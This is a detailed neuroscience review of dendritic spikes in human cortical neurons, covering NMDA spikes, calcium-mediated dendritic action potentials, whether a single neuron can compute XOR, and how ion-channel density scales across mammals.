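Even if each human branch behaves like a rodent one, a human neuron could produce more independent NMDA spikes because it has more branches. Eyal and colleagues searched for the largest number of NMDA spikes that a model neuron could produce at once without any merging. They activated just enough synapses to make each chosen terminal branch spike, and counted two spikes as independent if the voltage at the fork between them stayed below −40 mV. The maximum averaged 24.8 ± 4.4 spikes in six human models and 13.7 ± 2.1 in three rat models.

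The human neurons had about 45 basal terminal branches, 1.4 times as many as the 31 in rodents. The number of independent spikes, however, was 1.8 times as large. The rest of the difference probably comes from the length of the human terminals, which isolates their tips from each other.

The result gives some support to Kanari and colleagues, who assumed in their argument about storage that branches respond separately. But 25 is far below the roughly 115 branches they counted in an average human neuron. Eyal and colleagues call 25 a lower bound, because branches that interfere when active together could still act separately at different times.

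The comparison is also limited because the three rat models were based on cells from somatosensory cortex and the human models on cells from temporal cortex. Neither group of models included dendritic voltage-gated calcium channels, which might link neighbouring branches. In a living brain, constant background input would make the membrane leakier, which would change the threshold for a spike and how far it spreads.

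A neuron would rarely use all 25 sites at once, because it would usually fire an action potential long before they were all active. Activating every site would take about 350 synapses, at about 14 per terminal branch. In the simulations, about 135 active synapses gave the neuron a 50% chance of firing.

Clustering the synapses did not reduce that number on average. The human neurons needed 133 ± 16 synapses when these were scattered at random and 136 ± 38 when they were in groups of 20. Four groups (80 synapses) were sometimes enough, but in other cases 200 clustered synapses were not. Groups near the soma were the most effective, since distant groups lost much of their signal on the way there. Groups on the same branch became less effective once the voltage there was close to its maximum. A rat model needed about 125 scattered or 145 clustered synapses.

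NMDA spikes therefore make the output of these model neurons depend more on which synapses are active together, without making the neurons more sensitive overall. The spikes also last long enough to produce bursts more often. A rodent neuron model includes this dependence on location, which a point neuron cannot reproduce, but it might have too few independent branches to represent a human cell.

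It is also uncertain how often 20 neighbouring synapses are active together in a human brain, because the experimenters and modellers chose which ones to activate. Electron microscopy gives a density of 0.88 synapses per micrometre. At that density, a 20 µm stretch of human dendrite has only about 18 synapses, and activating all of them might not be enough at an average site. The estimate of 30,000 synapses per neuron implies about 52 in the same stretch, of which fewer than half would need to be active.

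## Which action potentials arise in human layer 2/3 dendrites?

NMDA spikes need glutamate, but human layer 2/3 dendrites can also spike in response to injected current alone. Gidon and colleagues found that injected current can trigger a calcium-mediated dendritic action potential (dCaAP), which is largest at threshold and shrinks as the current increases further. A second laboratory later found sodium spikes in the same class of neuron. No laboratory outside the original group appears to have replicated the dCaAP.

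### Triggering a spike in the dendrite

Gidon and colleagues recorded from 52 dendrites in tissue from 30 patients aged 15 to 68. They placed one pipette on the soma and another on the apical dendrite, injected steps of current into the dendrite, and observed which part of the cell fired first.

When the dendritic pipette was an average of 170 µm from the soma, the soma fired first and its action potential travelled back into the dendrite. At an average of 323 µm, the dendrite fired first or fired alone. The researchers describe these dendritic action potentials (dCaAPs) in 39 cells, about three quarters of the total if each dendrite came from a different cell. During a steady current, 27 cells produced a train of dCaAPs, averaging 4.6 per second. The other 12 produced only one, soon after the current began.

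The current needed to trigger a dCaAP varied between cells. In one cell, 260 pA was enough at a site 417 µm from the soma. To imitate a volley of synaptic input, the researchers also injected brief currents that rose over 2 to 20 ms and then faded. These triggered dCaAPs too, so a long, steady step is not necessary. The researchers did not try to trigger dCaAPs by activating real synapses.

dCaAPs were on average 4.4 ms wide at half their height (range 2.6 to 8.0 ms, 32 cells). They were usually wider than back-propagating action potentials and rose more gradually. Their amplitude at threshold averaged 44 mV but ranged from 13 to 67 mV. Back-propagating action potentials shrank with distance from the soma, with a length constant of 290 µm. dCaAP amplitude did not depend on this distance, which suggests that dCaAPs start at different places in different dendrites.

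When a back-propagating action potential met a dCaAP, the two voltages roughly added. Two action potentials that collide in an axon, by contrast, cancel each other, because each leaves behind sodium channels that cannot immediately reopen. The addition in the dendrite would make sense if different channels carry the two events.

### Evidence for a calcium spike

To find out which channels the dCaAP needs, the researchers applied tetrodotoxin, which blocks most sodium channels in neurons. It did not stop dCaAPs in four cells. A few sodium channels resist this drug, so in one test the researchers also replaced the sodium in the bath with a larger ion that cannot carry the current, and the dCaAPs persisted.

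Cadmium, which blocks voltage-gated calcium channels, abolished dCaAPs in all five cells tested. In the three cells recorded for long enough, the dCaAPs returned after the researchers washed out the drug. NMDA receptors are an unlikely source of the spikes because the researchers injected current without adding glutamate.

These results are good evidence for a calcium spike in the cells tested, but at most nine of the 39 cells with dCaAPs were tested. The researchers identified the events in the other cells by their shape and timing, so sodium channels may have contributed to some of those events.

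### Many dCaAPs do not reach the soma

Of 37 classified cells, 17 had dCaAPs that triggered action potentials at the soma. In the other 20, the dCaAPs stayed in the dendrite. Recording sites averaged 265 µm from the soma in the first group and 335 µm in the second, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Passive loss could explain many of the failures. A steady voltage travelling towards the soma fell with a length constant of 195 µm, so only about 19% would remain after 323 µm. At that distance, a steady 44 mV signal would add about 8 mV at the soma, and a dCaAP of the same size would add less because it is brief. This estimate is rough, since the dendrite may regenerate part of the signal on the way.

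When a dCaAP made the soma fire, it triggered a single action potential, never a burst. In 11 of the 17 cells, some of these action potentials came late, 22 to 117 ms after the dCaAP. The dCaAP ends long before then, and the researchers do not identify what causes the delay.

### Why does stronger current produce a smaller spike?

An ordinary action potential is all-or-none. Below threshold it does not occur, and above threshold its amplitude stays almost the same however strong the current is. A dCaAP also has a threshold, but more current makes it smaller. Gidon and colleagues measured the first dCaAP in each recording from 12 dendrites and fitted an exponential decay to the amplitudes. If the amplitude falls towards zero, as it does in their simulation, the curve is

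A(I) = 0 for I < Iₜₕ, and A(I) = Aₜₕ·exp(−(I/Iₜₕ − 1)/0.39) for I ≥ Iₜₕ.

Here I is the injected current, Iₜₕ is the threshold current, and Aₜₕ is the amplitude at threshold. For somatic action potentials, the fitted constant was 82 instead of 0.39, which makes the curve almost flat. The two fits give the following amplitudes.

| Injected current | dCaAP amplitude | Amplitude of somatic action potential |
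|---|---|---|
| Below threshold | No spike | No spike |
| At threshold | 100% | 100% |
| 10% above threshold | 77% | Nearly 100% |
| 25% above threshold | 53% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% above threshold | 28% | 99% |
| Twice the threshold | 8% | 99% |

The dCaAPs became wider with stronger current, but the product of their amplitude and width still fell. The threshold and the steepness of the decline varied between dendrites, so the same input might produce a large spike in one dendrite and a small one in another.

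The decline can affect the cell's output. Among 12 cells with repeated dCaAPs that reached the soma, four fired less as the dendritic current increased. The cell with a threshold of 260 pA fired one or two action potentials at 260 and 275 pA, but none at lower or higher currents. Injecting stronger current into the soma of the same cells produced more action potentials. The 12 dendrites used for the curve had dCaAPs that did not reach the soma, so the evidence that the decline affects output comes from the four cells that fired less. Gidon and colleagues used this kind of non-monotonic response to simulate XOR in a single neuron.

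The calcium spike of rat layer 5 neurons differs from the dCaAP in almost everything except the ion that carries it.

| | Action potential at the soma | Calcium spike in rat layer 5 | dCaAP in human layer 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main inward current | Sodium | Calcium | Calcium |
| Duration | A few milliseconds | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | 4.4 ms on average |
| Effect of stronger current on the spike | Almost none | Larger spike | Smaller spike |
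| Effect on output | Travels down the axon | Typically a burst | One action potential or none |

Rat layer 2/3 dendrites are a closer match to the human ones. They also produce spikes 2 to 4 ms wide, which can stay in the dendrite near threshold. But rodent layer 2/3 dendrites fire at most one spike, at the start of a steady current, whereas most of the human dendrites fired repeatedly. Fişek and Häusser also see a resemblance to calcium spikes in the rodent cerebellum, and ask whether the human spikes are a distinct type or one end of a continuum.

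### A potassium current as a possible cause

The calcium channels explain how a dCaAP begins, but not why stronger current makes it smaller. In their supplement, Gidon and colleagues test one possible explanation, a potassium current through BK channels. These channels open when the voltage rises and when calcium accumulates inside the cell. Potassium then flows out and lowers the voltage again. Human neurons have BK channels, and in rodents potassium channels of this kind help shape calcium spikes.

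The researchers simulated a single piece of dendrite with calcium channels, BK channels, a leak and a pump that removes calcium. Stronger current raises the voltage and lets in more calcium, which opens more BK channels. The outward potassium current then opposes the calcium current and limits the next spike. The simulated dCaAPs had about the right height, width and slow rise, and they shrank with stronger current. Slowing the pump kept calcium in the dendrite longer and made the spikes shrink more steeply. The researchers could not reproduce the decline without BK-like channels that responded to both voltage and calcium.

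The model has a serious gap. The first dCaAP in each simulation was too large, and the researchers cut it off in their plots instead of adding another mechanism to reduce it. But they had measured the decline in real dendrites on the first dCaAP of each recording. The model can therefore explain why later spikes in a train shrink, once calcium has built up, but not the measured decline, which it was meant to explain. The researchers also adjusted the speed of the BK channels to get the right waveform, and they report no experiment blocking these channels in human tissue.

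Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, propose depolarization block instead, a state in which strong input holds the voltage too high for the cell to produce separate spikes. In their simulations, continuous synaptic input to a human dendrite first triggered dCaAPs. As the input grew, it suppressed them and left the dendrite at a steady high voltage.

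However, Li and colleagues took the dCaAP current from the earlier XOR simulation, which contains no individual calcium channels. A formula reduces the current whenever a spike starts above the threshold of −36 mV. With their values, a dCaAP that starts 12 mV above threshold has about 37% of the full current. Because this decline is built into the simulation, the simulation can show its effects but not its cause. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation comes from a model and needs testing in real neurons.

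Blocking BK channels in a slice would help show why calcium-mediated dendritic action potentials (dCaAPs) shrink when the injected current rises well above threshold. If potassium current through BK channels causes the decline, dCaAPs should stay large during the block. If strong depolarization instead leaves too few calcium channels able to open, the block should not restore them.

### Which calcium channels are present?

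Cadmium blocks several types of calcium channel, so it does not show which one produces the dCaAP. Szöts and colleagues mapped calcium signals from back-propagating action potentials in 43 cells from 34 patients, many of whom had surgery for tumours or hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain). Their map suggests some candidates.

To find out which channels let the calcium in, the researchers applied drugs that each mainly block one type. L-, N- and R-type channels need a large depolarization to open, while T-type channels open closer to the resting voltage. The percentages below compare the average signals before and after each drug.

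| Channel type blocked | Cells | Reduction 0–50 µm from the soma | Reduction 50–100 µm | Reduction 100–150 µm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-type | 5 | 24% | 23% | Too few sites |
| N-type | 2 | 28% | 36% | Too few sites |
| R-type | 3 | 21% | 29% | 14% (not significant) |
| T-type | 4 | 22% | 20% | 25% |

All four channel types contributed to the calcium signal. Blocking N-type channels had the largest effect 50 to 100 µm from the soma, where the signal peaks, and was the only treatment that significantly changed the shape of the map. Only T-type channels clearly contributed beyond 100 µm.

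These percentages are not separate shares of the calcium current. In the 50 to 100 µm stretch they add up to 108%, although cadmium, which blocks all four channel types, reduced the signal there by only 65%. Each drug may affect more than one channel type, as Szöts and colleagues acknowledge, and the measurements come from different cells. The ranking of the channels is also uncertain because each drug was tested on only two to five cells.

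The map does not test whether dCaAPs exist, because Szöts and colleagues stimulated only the soma and did not record the voltage in the dendrite. A calcium signal can show that channels opened as an action potential passed, but not that those channels can start a spike themselves. They also tested drugs only up to 150 µm from the soma, while the sites with dCaAPs were on average more than twice as far away.

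The cells may also differ from those in the dCaAP study. Their somas lay about 400 µm below the brain surface on average, compared with about 850 µm in that study, and human layer 2/3 neurons vary with depth. The map shows that human dendrites contain suitable channels, which makes a calcium spike more plausible. But rodent dendrites contain them too, so their presence does not explain the dCaAP's unusual response to stronger current.

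### Do sodium spikes contradict the dCaAP?

Gooch and colleagues (2022), in *High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons*, recorded from the soma and apical dendrites of neurons in human and rat temporal cortex. In both species, excitatory input to the dendrite triggered spikes carried by sodium channels. These spikes arose over a wide range of input strengths and travelled reliably to the soma. The main difference between the species was that the larger human dendritic tree had more sites where spikes could start. Helen Gooch suggests in Neuroscience News' *New Window Into Brain’s Computational Function* that these additional sites could be one reason for the human brain's greater processing power.

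The paper's abstract and highlights mention only sodium spikes. They report neither dCaAPs nor a failed search for them.

A dendrite can have both sodium and calcium channels, so both findings could be correct, but they are harder to reconcile as descriptions of how the same kind of dendrite normally responds. The sodium spikes occur over a wide range of inputs and reliably reach the soma, while dCaAPs shrink as the input rises just above threshold and fail to make the soma fire in more than half of the cells. Cadmium mostly spares the sodium channels of neurons, so if sodium spikes are easy to trigger, it is also unclear why five cells had no dendritic spikes after cadmium was applied. Perhaps the current in those tests was too weak to trigger a sodium spike.

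The kind of input might also matter, because a slowly rising voltage can inactivate sodium channels before they produce a spike, which would favour calcium spikes. But Gidon and colleagues also saw dCaAPs with a current that rose within 2 ms, so this explanation is incomplete. The two groups may have sampled different parts of the dendrite or different depths of layer 2/3.

Gooch and colleagues' design is better for comparing species because they recorded from human and rat neurons in the same study. Gidon and colleagues recorded only from human tissue and relied on earlier work for the rodent comparison. Still, their drug tests are direct evidence that some human dendrites can produce calcium spikes, and finding sodium spikes elsewhere does not refute that.

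*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a 2024 review, contrasts the two studies and calls for more research. Yoon's experiments showed no anti-coincidence, but this is only weak evidence against dCaAPs, because the uncaging may not have driven the apical dendrite far enough past the threshold.

A direct replication would need a pipette on the dendrite, about 300 µm or more from the soma, and current steps that reach well above threshold. The experimenter could then apply tetrodotoxin, followed by cadmium, to the same dendrite. A spike that persists in tetrodotoxin, shrinks with stronger current and disappears in cadmium would confirm the dCaAP. If tetrodotoxin removed every dendritic spike in a large sample, dCaAPs would probably be rare or limited to particular cells or conditions.

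## Can a single human neuron compute XOR?

A simulated apical dendrite of a human layer 2/3 neuron can compute XOR, but no experiment appears to have shown a living human neuron doing so. The simulation relies on the calcium-mediated dendritic action potential (dCaAP), which shrinks as its input grows. Later simulations differ on how much of the dendrite's result reaches the soma. Yoon saw no sign of the effect when activating spines on real human dendrites.

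### Why a point neuron fails

XOR, or exclusive or, is true when exactly one of two inputs is active.

| X | Y | X AND Y | X OR Y | X XOR Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A unit that computes XOR detects whether its inputs differ. Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2025), in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, compare this to certain cells in the retina, which respond to differences in brightness across their field of view but not to uniform light, and so can detect edges.

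With two inputs, a point neuron fires when the weighted sum w₁X + w₂Y exceeds its threshold θ. To compute XOR, it would have to meet four conditions:

- It is silent at (0,0), so 0 must not exceed θ, which means θ ≥ 0.
- It fires at (1,0), so w₁ > θ.
- It fires at (0,1), so w₂ > θ.
- It is silent at (1,1), so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. Any point neuron that stays silent without input and responds to each input alone must therefore also respond to both together.

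No choice of weights avoids the contradiction, and replacing the hard threshold with a smooth function doesn't help as long as the output rises with the total input. The four input pairs can be drawn as the corners of a square, which a point neuron can only divide with a straight line. The two corners where XOR is true are diagonally opposite, so no line separates them from the other two, which makes XOR linearly non-separable.

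According to the review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, the first artificial neural networks, called perceptrons, could compute AND, OR and NOT, but XOR needed a network with more layers.

### How a shrinking spike solves the problem

The proof assumes that more input never reduces the response. A dCaAP breaks this assumption because it is largest at threshold. As an illustration, suppose a dendrite responds to a total input I with amplitude

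A(I) = 0 for I < 1, and A(I) = exp(−(I − 1)/0.3) for I ≥ 1.

If each input has strength 1, the response is 0 with no input, A(1) = 1 with one input, and A(2) = exp(−3.33), or about 0.04, with both. An output stage that fires when A is above 0.5 computes XOR, because it fires only when exactly one input is active.

The dendrite computes XOR only if the strength of its inputs suits its response curve. With weaker or stronger inputs, the same dendrite with the same output threshold computes a different function or none at all.

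| Strength of each input | Response to one input | Response to both | Function computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | None (always silent) |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.72 | AND |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.14 | None (always silent) |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.04 | XOR |
| 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.01 | XOR |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.001 | None (always silent) |

XOR works only if each input is between 1 and about 1.2 times the threshold. Lowering the output threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the upper limit to about 1.7. A real neuron would need some way to keep its synaptic inputs within this range, for example through learning.

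This sensitivity also makes the dendrite flexible. Soursou (2019) varied the number and type of synapses in a model neuron with dCaAPs. The dendrite could reproduce every logical operation she tested, and the soma could reproduce all except the negative ones, which invert a result. The study, *Anti-coincidence detection in the dendrites of human layer 2/3 neocortical neurons*, is a master's thesis from the laboratory of Panayiota Poirazi, who helped develop the original XOR model.

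### The simulated neuron

Gidon and colleagues based their simulation on the traced shape of a human layer 2/3 neuron. They gave the soma sodium and potassium channels and left the dendrites passive, apart from one compartment of the apical dendrite, 550 µm from the soma, which could produce dCaAPs. They built the declining response into the model as a formula. A current of 220 pA is enough to trigger a dCaAP, and with stronger current the amplitude falls with a decay constant of 0.3, slightly more steeply than the average of 0.39 in the recordings.

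Two groups of 25 excitatory synapses represented the inputs X and Y. Both groups targeted the same region of the apical dendrite, and each synapse was active 20 times a second, so each group delivered about 500 synaptic events per second. Another 100 excitatory synapses, scattered over the whole dendritic tree, supplied background activity.

Either pathway alone triggered large dCaAPs. When both were active, they pushed the voltage further above the threshold and the dCaAPs became much smaller. Gidon and colleagues call this anti-coincidence. The calcium spike in rodent layer 5 neurons instead favours two inputs arriving together.

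Adding 20 inhibitory synapses to the same region while X and Y were both active restored the dCaAPs to their full size. The inhibition lowered the voltage back towards the threshold, where the dendrite's spikes are largest. In this model, inhibition can therefore make a dendrite more active, and it changes the logic because the dendrite now responds to X and Y together. Excitation in the cortex usually comes with some inhibition, so whether a real dendrite computes XOR may depend on the balance between them.

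The experiments and the simulation support different parts of the claim. The recordings show that dCaAPs shrink when a single pipette injects more current into the dendrite. The experiments did not activate two groups of synapses separately and then together. This was done only in the model, where the result follows almost directly from the built-in curve once the two inputs are strong enough.

Later accounts often omit that the evidence for XOR in a single human neuron comes from a simulation. *Chalcogenide optomemristors for multi-factor neuromorphic computation* (2021), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, describes a single-neuron solution to XOR as "confirmed experimentally in the human brain". Hu and colleagues write that the human spike can implement XOR within a single dendritic branch, without mentioning the simulation.

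### Does the soma receive the result?

A dendritic XOR result affects other neurons only if it changes the cell's axonal output. With the length constant of 195 µm that Gidon and colleagues measured, about 6% of a steady voltage would reach the soma from 550 µm away, so a 44 mV signal would add less than 3 mV there. In their summary diagram, the apical dendrite computes XOR, but the neuron's output is OR because the soma fires when either or both inputs are active. The basal and tuft branches compute AND through NMDA spikes.

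The researchers also simulated a version in which the dCaAP could influence the soma more strongly. They moved the dCaAP site to 287 µm from the soma, made the spike larger (about 60 mV instead of 50 mV) and used 35 synapses per pathway.

| Active synapses | Firing rate at the soma |
|---|---|
| X | 1.7 Hz |
| X and Y | 0.54 Hz |
| X and Y, with inhibition of the distant apical dendrite | 1.5 Hz |
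| X, with inhibition of the basal dendrites | 0.25 Hz |

Adding the second excitatory pathway cut the firing rate by about two thirds. This drop is in the right direction for XOR, but the soma still fired sometimes when both inputs were active. Inhibition on the distant apical dendrite restored the dCaAPs and most of the firing, while inhibition on the basal dendrites left the dCaAPs intact but kept the soma from responding to them.

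Papoutsi and Gidon published the code for these simulations. Kořenek and colleagues used the model to measure how reliably it computes XOR when the inputs keep changing. They simulated 100 seconds of activity, setting each pathway's input to weak (0) or strong (1) every 250 ms, and classified the dendrite as active or inactive in each 250 ms window.

They used mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If X and Y are independent and each is active half the time, knowing either one alone gives 0 bits about the output of a perfect XOR gate, and knowing both gives 1 bit.

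The simulated dendrite showed this pattern imperfectly. Neither input alone carried detectable information about the dendrite's activity, but together they carried 0.46 bits when the dCaAP site was 550 µm from the soma and 0.56 bits when it was 287 µm away.

Much less information reached the soma. For the nearer site, where some dCaAPs trigger action potentials, the link from the dendrite to the soma had a strength of only 0.04 bits. Kořenek and colleagues still describe the soma's responses as an XOR pattern, but a less accurate one because transmission from the dendrite is noisy. The firing rates in the earlier simulation suggest another reason. In 250 ms, a rate of 1.7 Hz produces about 0.4 action potentials on average and a rate of 0.54 Hz about 0.1, so most 250 ms windows contain none in either case. A receiving neuron would have to wait several seconds, or combine the output of many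 such cells, to tell the two rates apart.

Li and colleagues reached a more favourable result with the same formula for the dCaAP. In their simulations, either pathway alone made the soma fire, but both together silenced it because depolarization block spread from the dendrite to the soma. They ran the test 20 times at each of two input rates, with different random input each time, and 18 to 20 of the runs at each rate gave the full XOR pattern.

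This required strong and sustained input. In one example, 140 synapses blocked the soma when each was active 40 times a second, but the soma kept firing when each was active 10 times a second. The higher rate amounts to 5,600 synaptic events per second, compared with about 1,000 for both pathways in the original XOR simulation. The model had no inhibitory synapses, which would counteract such a build-up in a living brain. Li and colleagues also judged the output over a much longer period of constant input than the 250 ms windows Kořenek and colleagues used, and a longer period makes a clear result easier to obtain.

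If depolarization block is the right explanation, the ability to compute XOR may not be specific to human neurons. Li and colleagues expect the same computation in neurons with voltage-gated calcium channels generally, and rodent pyramidal neurons have these channels.

### No anti-coincidence in Yoon's experiments

When Yoon uncaged glutamate at up to 35 spines on a single tuft branch, the response at the soma showed no anti-coincidence. On some branches the amplification stopped growing, which Yoon attributes to saturation, since extra synapses add little current once the branch is near its maximum voltage.

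This is the most direct evidence against the XOR claim. Glutamate on spines resembles natural input more closely than current from a pipette does, and the tuft is a plausible place for inputs that drive the apical dendrite. If a falling response were a general property of these dendrites, it should appear in at least some cells as more spines became active. But Yoon mentions the result only in passing and did not design the experiment to test for XOR.

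The effect could have escaped notice partly because of the recording site. In more than half of the cells with dCaAPs in the earlier recordings, the dCaAPs triggered no action potentials at the soma. A dCaAP that shrank from 44 to 10 mV far out in the dendrite might change the voltage at the soma by only a few millivolts, and the growing synaptic input could hide that change. Gidon and colleagues saw the decline with a second pipette on the dendrite.

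The input in Yoon's experiments was also much shorter than in the simulations. The laser moved from one spine to the next every 0.12 ms, so it reached all 35 within about 4 ms and then stopped. Li and colleagues found that XOR failed in their model when all the synapses were active at once, because the voltage fell again before it could suppress the spikes. If their model has the mechanism right, this would explain Yoon's result. Gidon and colleagues had already tested fairly brief input in one recording from a real dendrite. They injected a current that rose over about 20 ms and faded over about 80 ms, and as they made it stronger, the dCaAPs shrank and the soma stopped firing. NMDA receptors also keep a synaptic response going for tens of milliseconds after the laser stops, so the difference in duration is smaller than the 4 ms suggests.

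The strength of the input may matter more than its duration. A dCaAP shrinks only once the input exceeds its threshold, and Yoon's input may not have reached that point. Thirty-five active tuft spines were often too few to make the soma fire. They were all on one branch, which can pass only a limited current to the rest of the apical dendrite once its voltage saturates. Two pathways with synapses on several branches could deliver more current.

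If that defence is right and 35 neighbouring spines cannot drive the dendrite past the peak of its response curve, natural inputs may seldom do so either. Yoon's result therefore makes it less likely that these cells routinely compute XOR, but it does not show that their dendrites are incapable of it.

### Other ways for a neuron to compute XOR

Theorists have held for decades that a single neuron with dendrites can compute XOR, although a point neuron cannot. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020) nonetheless reported that theorists had considered XOR unsolvable for a single neuron. Fromherz and Gaede published *Exclusive-OR function of a single arborized neuron* in 1993, and Zador, Claiborne and Brown modelled nonlinear pattern separation in single hippocampal neurons around the same time. *XOR at a Single Vertex* (2010), a paper on artificial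 dendrites, cites both. *CMOS-Memristor Dendrite Threshold Circuits* (2016) cites a further result that a simple on-off neuron can compute XOR with just one nonlinear dendrite.

One solution uses inhibition and doesn't require a spike specific to human neurons. Suppose X excites one dendrite and blocks another, while Y does the reverse. When only X or only Y is active, a signal travels down one dendrite and the cell fires. When both are active, each blocks the other's signal and the cell stays silent. *Chalcogenide optomemristors for multi-factor neuromorphic computation* demonstrates XOR in an artificial neuron with two dendrites and this kind of blocking, called shunting inhibition.

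The dCaAP differs in needing only excitation. If every part of a neuron responds at least as strongly when excitation increases, two excitatory inputs together always produce at least as much output as one, and XOR is impossible. NMDA spikes grow with input, so they cannot overcome this limit alone, but a dCaAP can do so at a single site on the dendrite. This adds to what dendrites are known to do, provided that synaptic input can produce it.

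Ordinary dendrites can compute other functions that a point neuron cannot. For example, a cell might have two branches, with inputs a and b on one and c and d on the other, and each branch might saturate so that two active inputs have no more effect than one. If the cell fires only when both branches are active, it computes (a OR b) AND (c OR d). A point neuron would need the summed weights w_a + w_c and w_b + w_d to exceed its threshold, but not w_a + w_b or w_c + w_d. This is impossible because both pairs of sums add up to the same total. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin whose title states that passive dendrites enable single neurons to compute linearly non-separable functions. The ability to compute functions that a point neuron cannot is therefore not evidence of a difference between humans and rodents.

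XOR itself is also a small computation. Three threshold units are enough:

- h₁ = 1 if X − Y > 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- h₂ = 1 if Y − X > 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- output = 1 if h₁ + h₂ > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The practical difference between XOR and OR may be smaller still, because the two disagree only when both inputs are active. If X and Y are independent and each is active 10% of the time, both are active 1% of the time, and a neuron computing OR gives the same output as one computing XOR the other 99%. XOR would matter more for inputs that are often active together. Its total contribution would also depend on how many sites in one neuron can compute it independently, and the model of Gidon and colleagues has only one.

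## Do the differences come from species, cell size or diseased tissue?

The answer depends on the finding. Neither cell size nor disease seems to account for the shape of human layer 2/3 neurons. Cell size alone cannot explain the low density of ion channels in human layer 5 neurons, but epilepsy or its treatment might explain part of it. For the calcium-mediated dendritic action potential (dCaAP), no one seems to have made the comparisons needed to tell whether species, cell size or disease is responsible.

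If a difference comes from species, it should remain when researchers compare human cells with equally long cells from other animals. If it comes from size, long and short cells of a single species should differ in the same way. If it comes from diseased tissue, it should vary with the patient's diagnosis and drugs. Most studies of human dendrites compare a human cell type with its smaller rodent counterpart, using tissue from epilepsy patients, so species, cell size and tissue health all differ at once.

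### A rule that nine of ten mammals follow

The 2018 recordings by Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues did not show whether sparse ion channels are peculiar to humans or typical of large neurons. To address this, Beaulieu-Laroche, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Allometric rules for mammalian cortical layer 5 neuron biophysics*, recorded from layer 5 pyramidal neurons in ten mammalian species and measured HCN channels and two types of voltage-gated potassium channel. MIT News' *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals* lists the species as Etruscan shrews, mice, gerbils, rats, guinea pigs, ferrets, rabbits, marmosets, macaques and humans.

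In nine of the species, larger neurons had a higher conductance per unit area of membrane. This offsets the fact that larger cells have less membrane per unit volume. Doubling every dimension of a cell gives it four times the membrane area but eight times the volume, so each unit of volume contains half as much membrane. If the conductance per unit area also doubles, the conductance per unit volume stays the same. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found that conductance per unit volume of brain was constant across the nine species.

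Human neurons did not follow the rule. *Vulnerability of Human Cerebellar Neurons to Degeneration in Ataxia-Causing Channelopathies* notes that they have the largest layer 5 cell bodies of the species compared, so at that size they should have had the highest conductances. Their potassium and HCN conductances were much lower than the rule predicts. Judging by the other mammals, a human neuron should have denser HCN channels than a rat neuron, but in the 2018 recordings the HCN current in human patches was only about a third of that in rat patches.

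The rule also affects how far signals travel, because higher membrane conductance shortens the length constant λ. A dendrite with twice the length and diameter behaves as follows.

| Conductance per unit area in the larger dendrite | Length constant | Dendrite's length in units of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled, as the rule predicts | Unchanged | 2 times as long |
| Unchanged | 1.41 times as long | 1.41 times as long |
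| Halved | 2 times as long | Unchanged |

In mammals that follow the rule, larger neurons should therefore lose more of their distant signals. Sparse channels in a human neuron would reduce this loss. The calculation is only a guide because it assumes that the whole resting conductance follows the rule, but many voltage-gated potassium channels are closed at rest.

A shortage of potassium channels also cannot explain why dendritic spikes are weak in human layer 5, because potassium current opposes spikes and having less of it should make a dendrite more excitable. The weak spikes must have another cause, such as a shortage of sodium or calcium channels, which the ten-species comparison did not measure.

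Mark Harnett, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the cortex seems to keep the number of channels per unit volume constant, and with it the energy used to pump ions. He suggests that humans departed from this pattern, which had restricted the size of the cortex, and could use the saved energy for more complex synapses or more frequent firing. He infers this from conductances rather than from measurements of energy use. Tore and colleagues, however, report that sodium and potassium currents overlap more during a human action potential than during a mouse one, so more sodium enters and the cell probably needs more energy to pump it out. Whether human neurons save energy overall would then depend partly on how often they fire.

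No other species in the comparison has layer 5 neurons as large as human ones, so the rule might not hold for any sufficiently large neuron. Recordings from great apes could test this, and Harnett's group has said it wants to study closer relatives of humans. Marmosets and macaques followed the rule, so the exception is not common to all primates.

### Some human features are primate features

In layer 2/3, by contrast, HCN channels have stronger effects in human neurons than in rodent ones. Radaelli, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *HCN channels reveal conserved and divergent physiology in supragranular pyramidal neurons*, investigated whether other primates share this feature. They found that upper-layer excitatory neurons express the HCN1 gene in New World monkeys, Old World monkeys and great apes. They also saw clear effects of HCN channels in recordings from squirrel monkeys and two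 species of macaque.

These effects grow stronger with depth in both macaques and humans, especially in one genetically defined cell type. In that type, they are stronger in macaques than in humans. Radaelli and colleagues conclude that primates have roughly conserved these properties for at least 36 million years. The layer 2/3 difference is therefore evidence against using rodent membrane properties in a human model, but it is not evidence of a human specialization.

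Human neurons thus show weaker HCN effects than macaque neurons in both layers. This difference could come from human evolution or from the source of the tissue, since the human cells come from surgical patients.

### Has anyone looked for dCaAPs in other animals?

Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers who reported dCaAPs in 2020, said at the time in a news item from the neuroscience centre ECN Berlin that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species. He said the activity might be uniquely complex in humans, uniquely simple in rodents, or something in between.

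No one seems to have published a direct test in another species since. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* states that rat layer 2/3 neurons lack the current behind dCaAPs, but it describes experiments only on human cells. Gooch and colleagues did record from rats and humans side by side, and reported sodium spikes in both.

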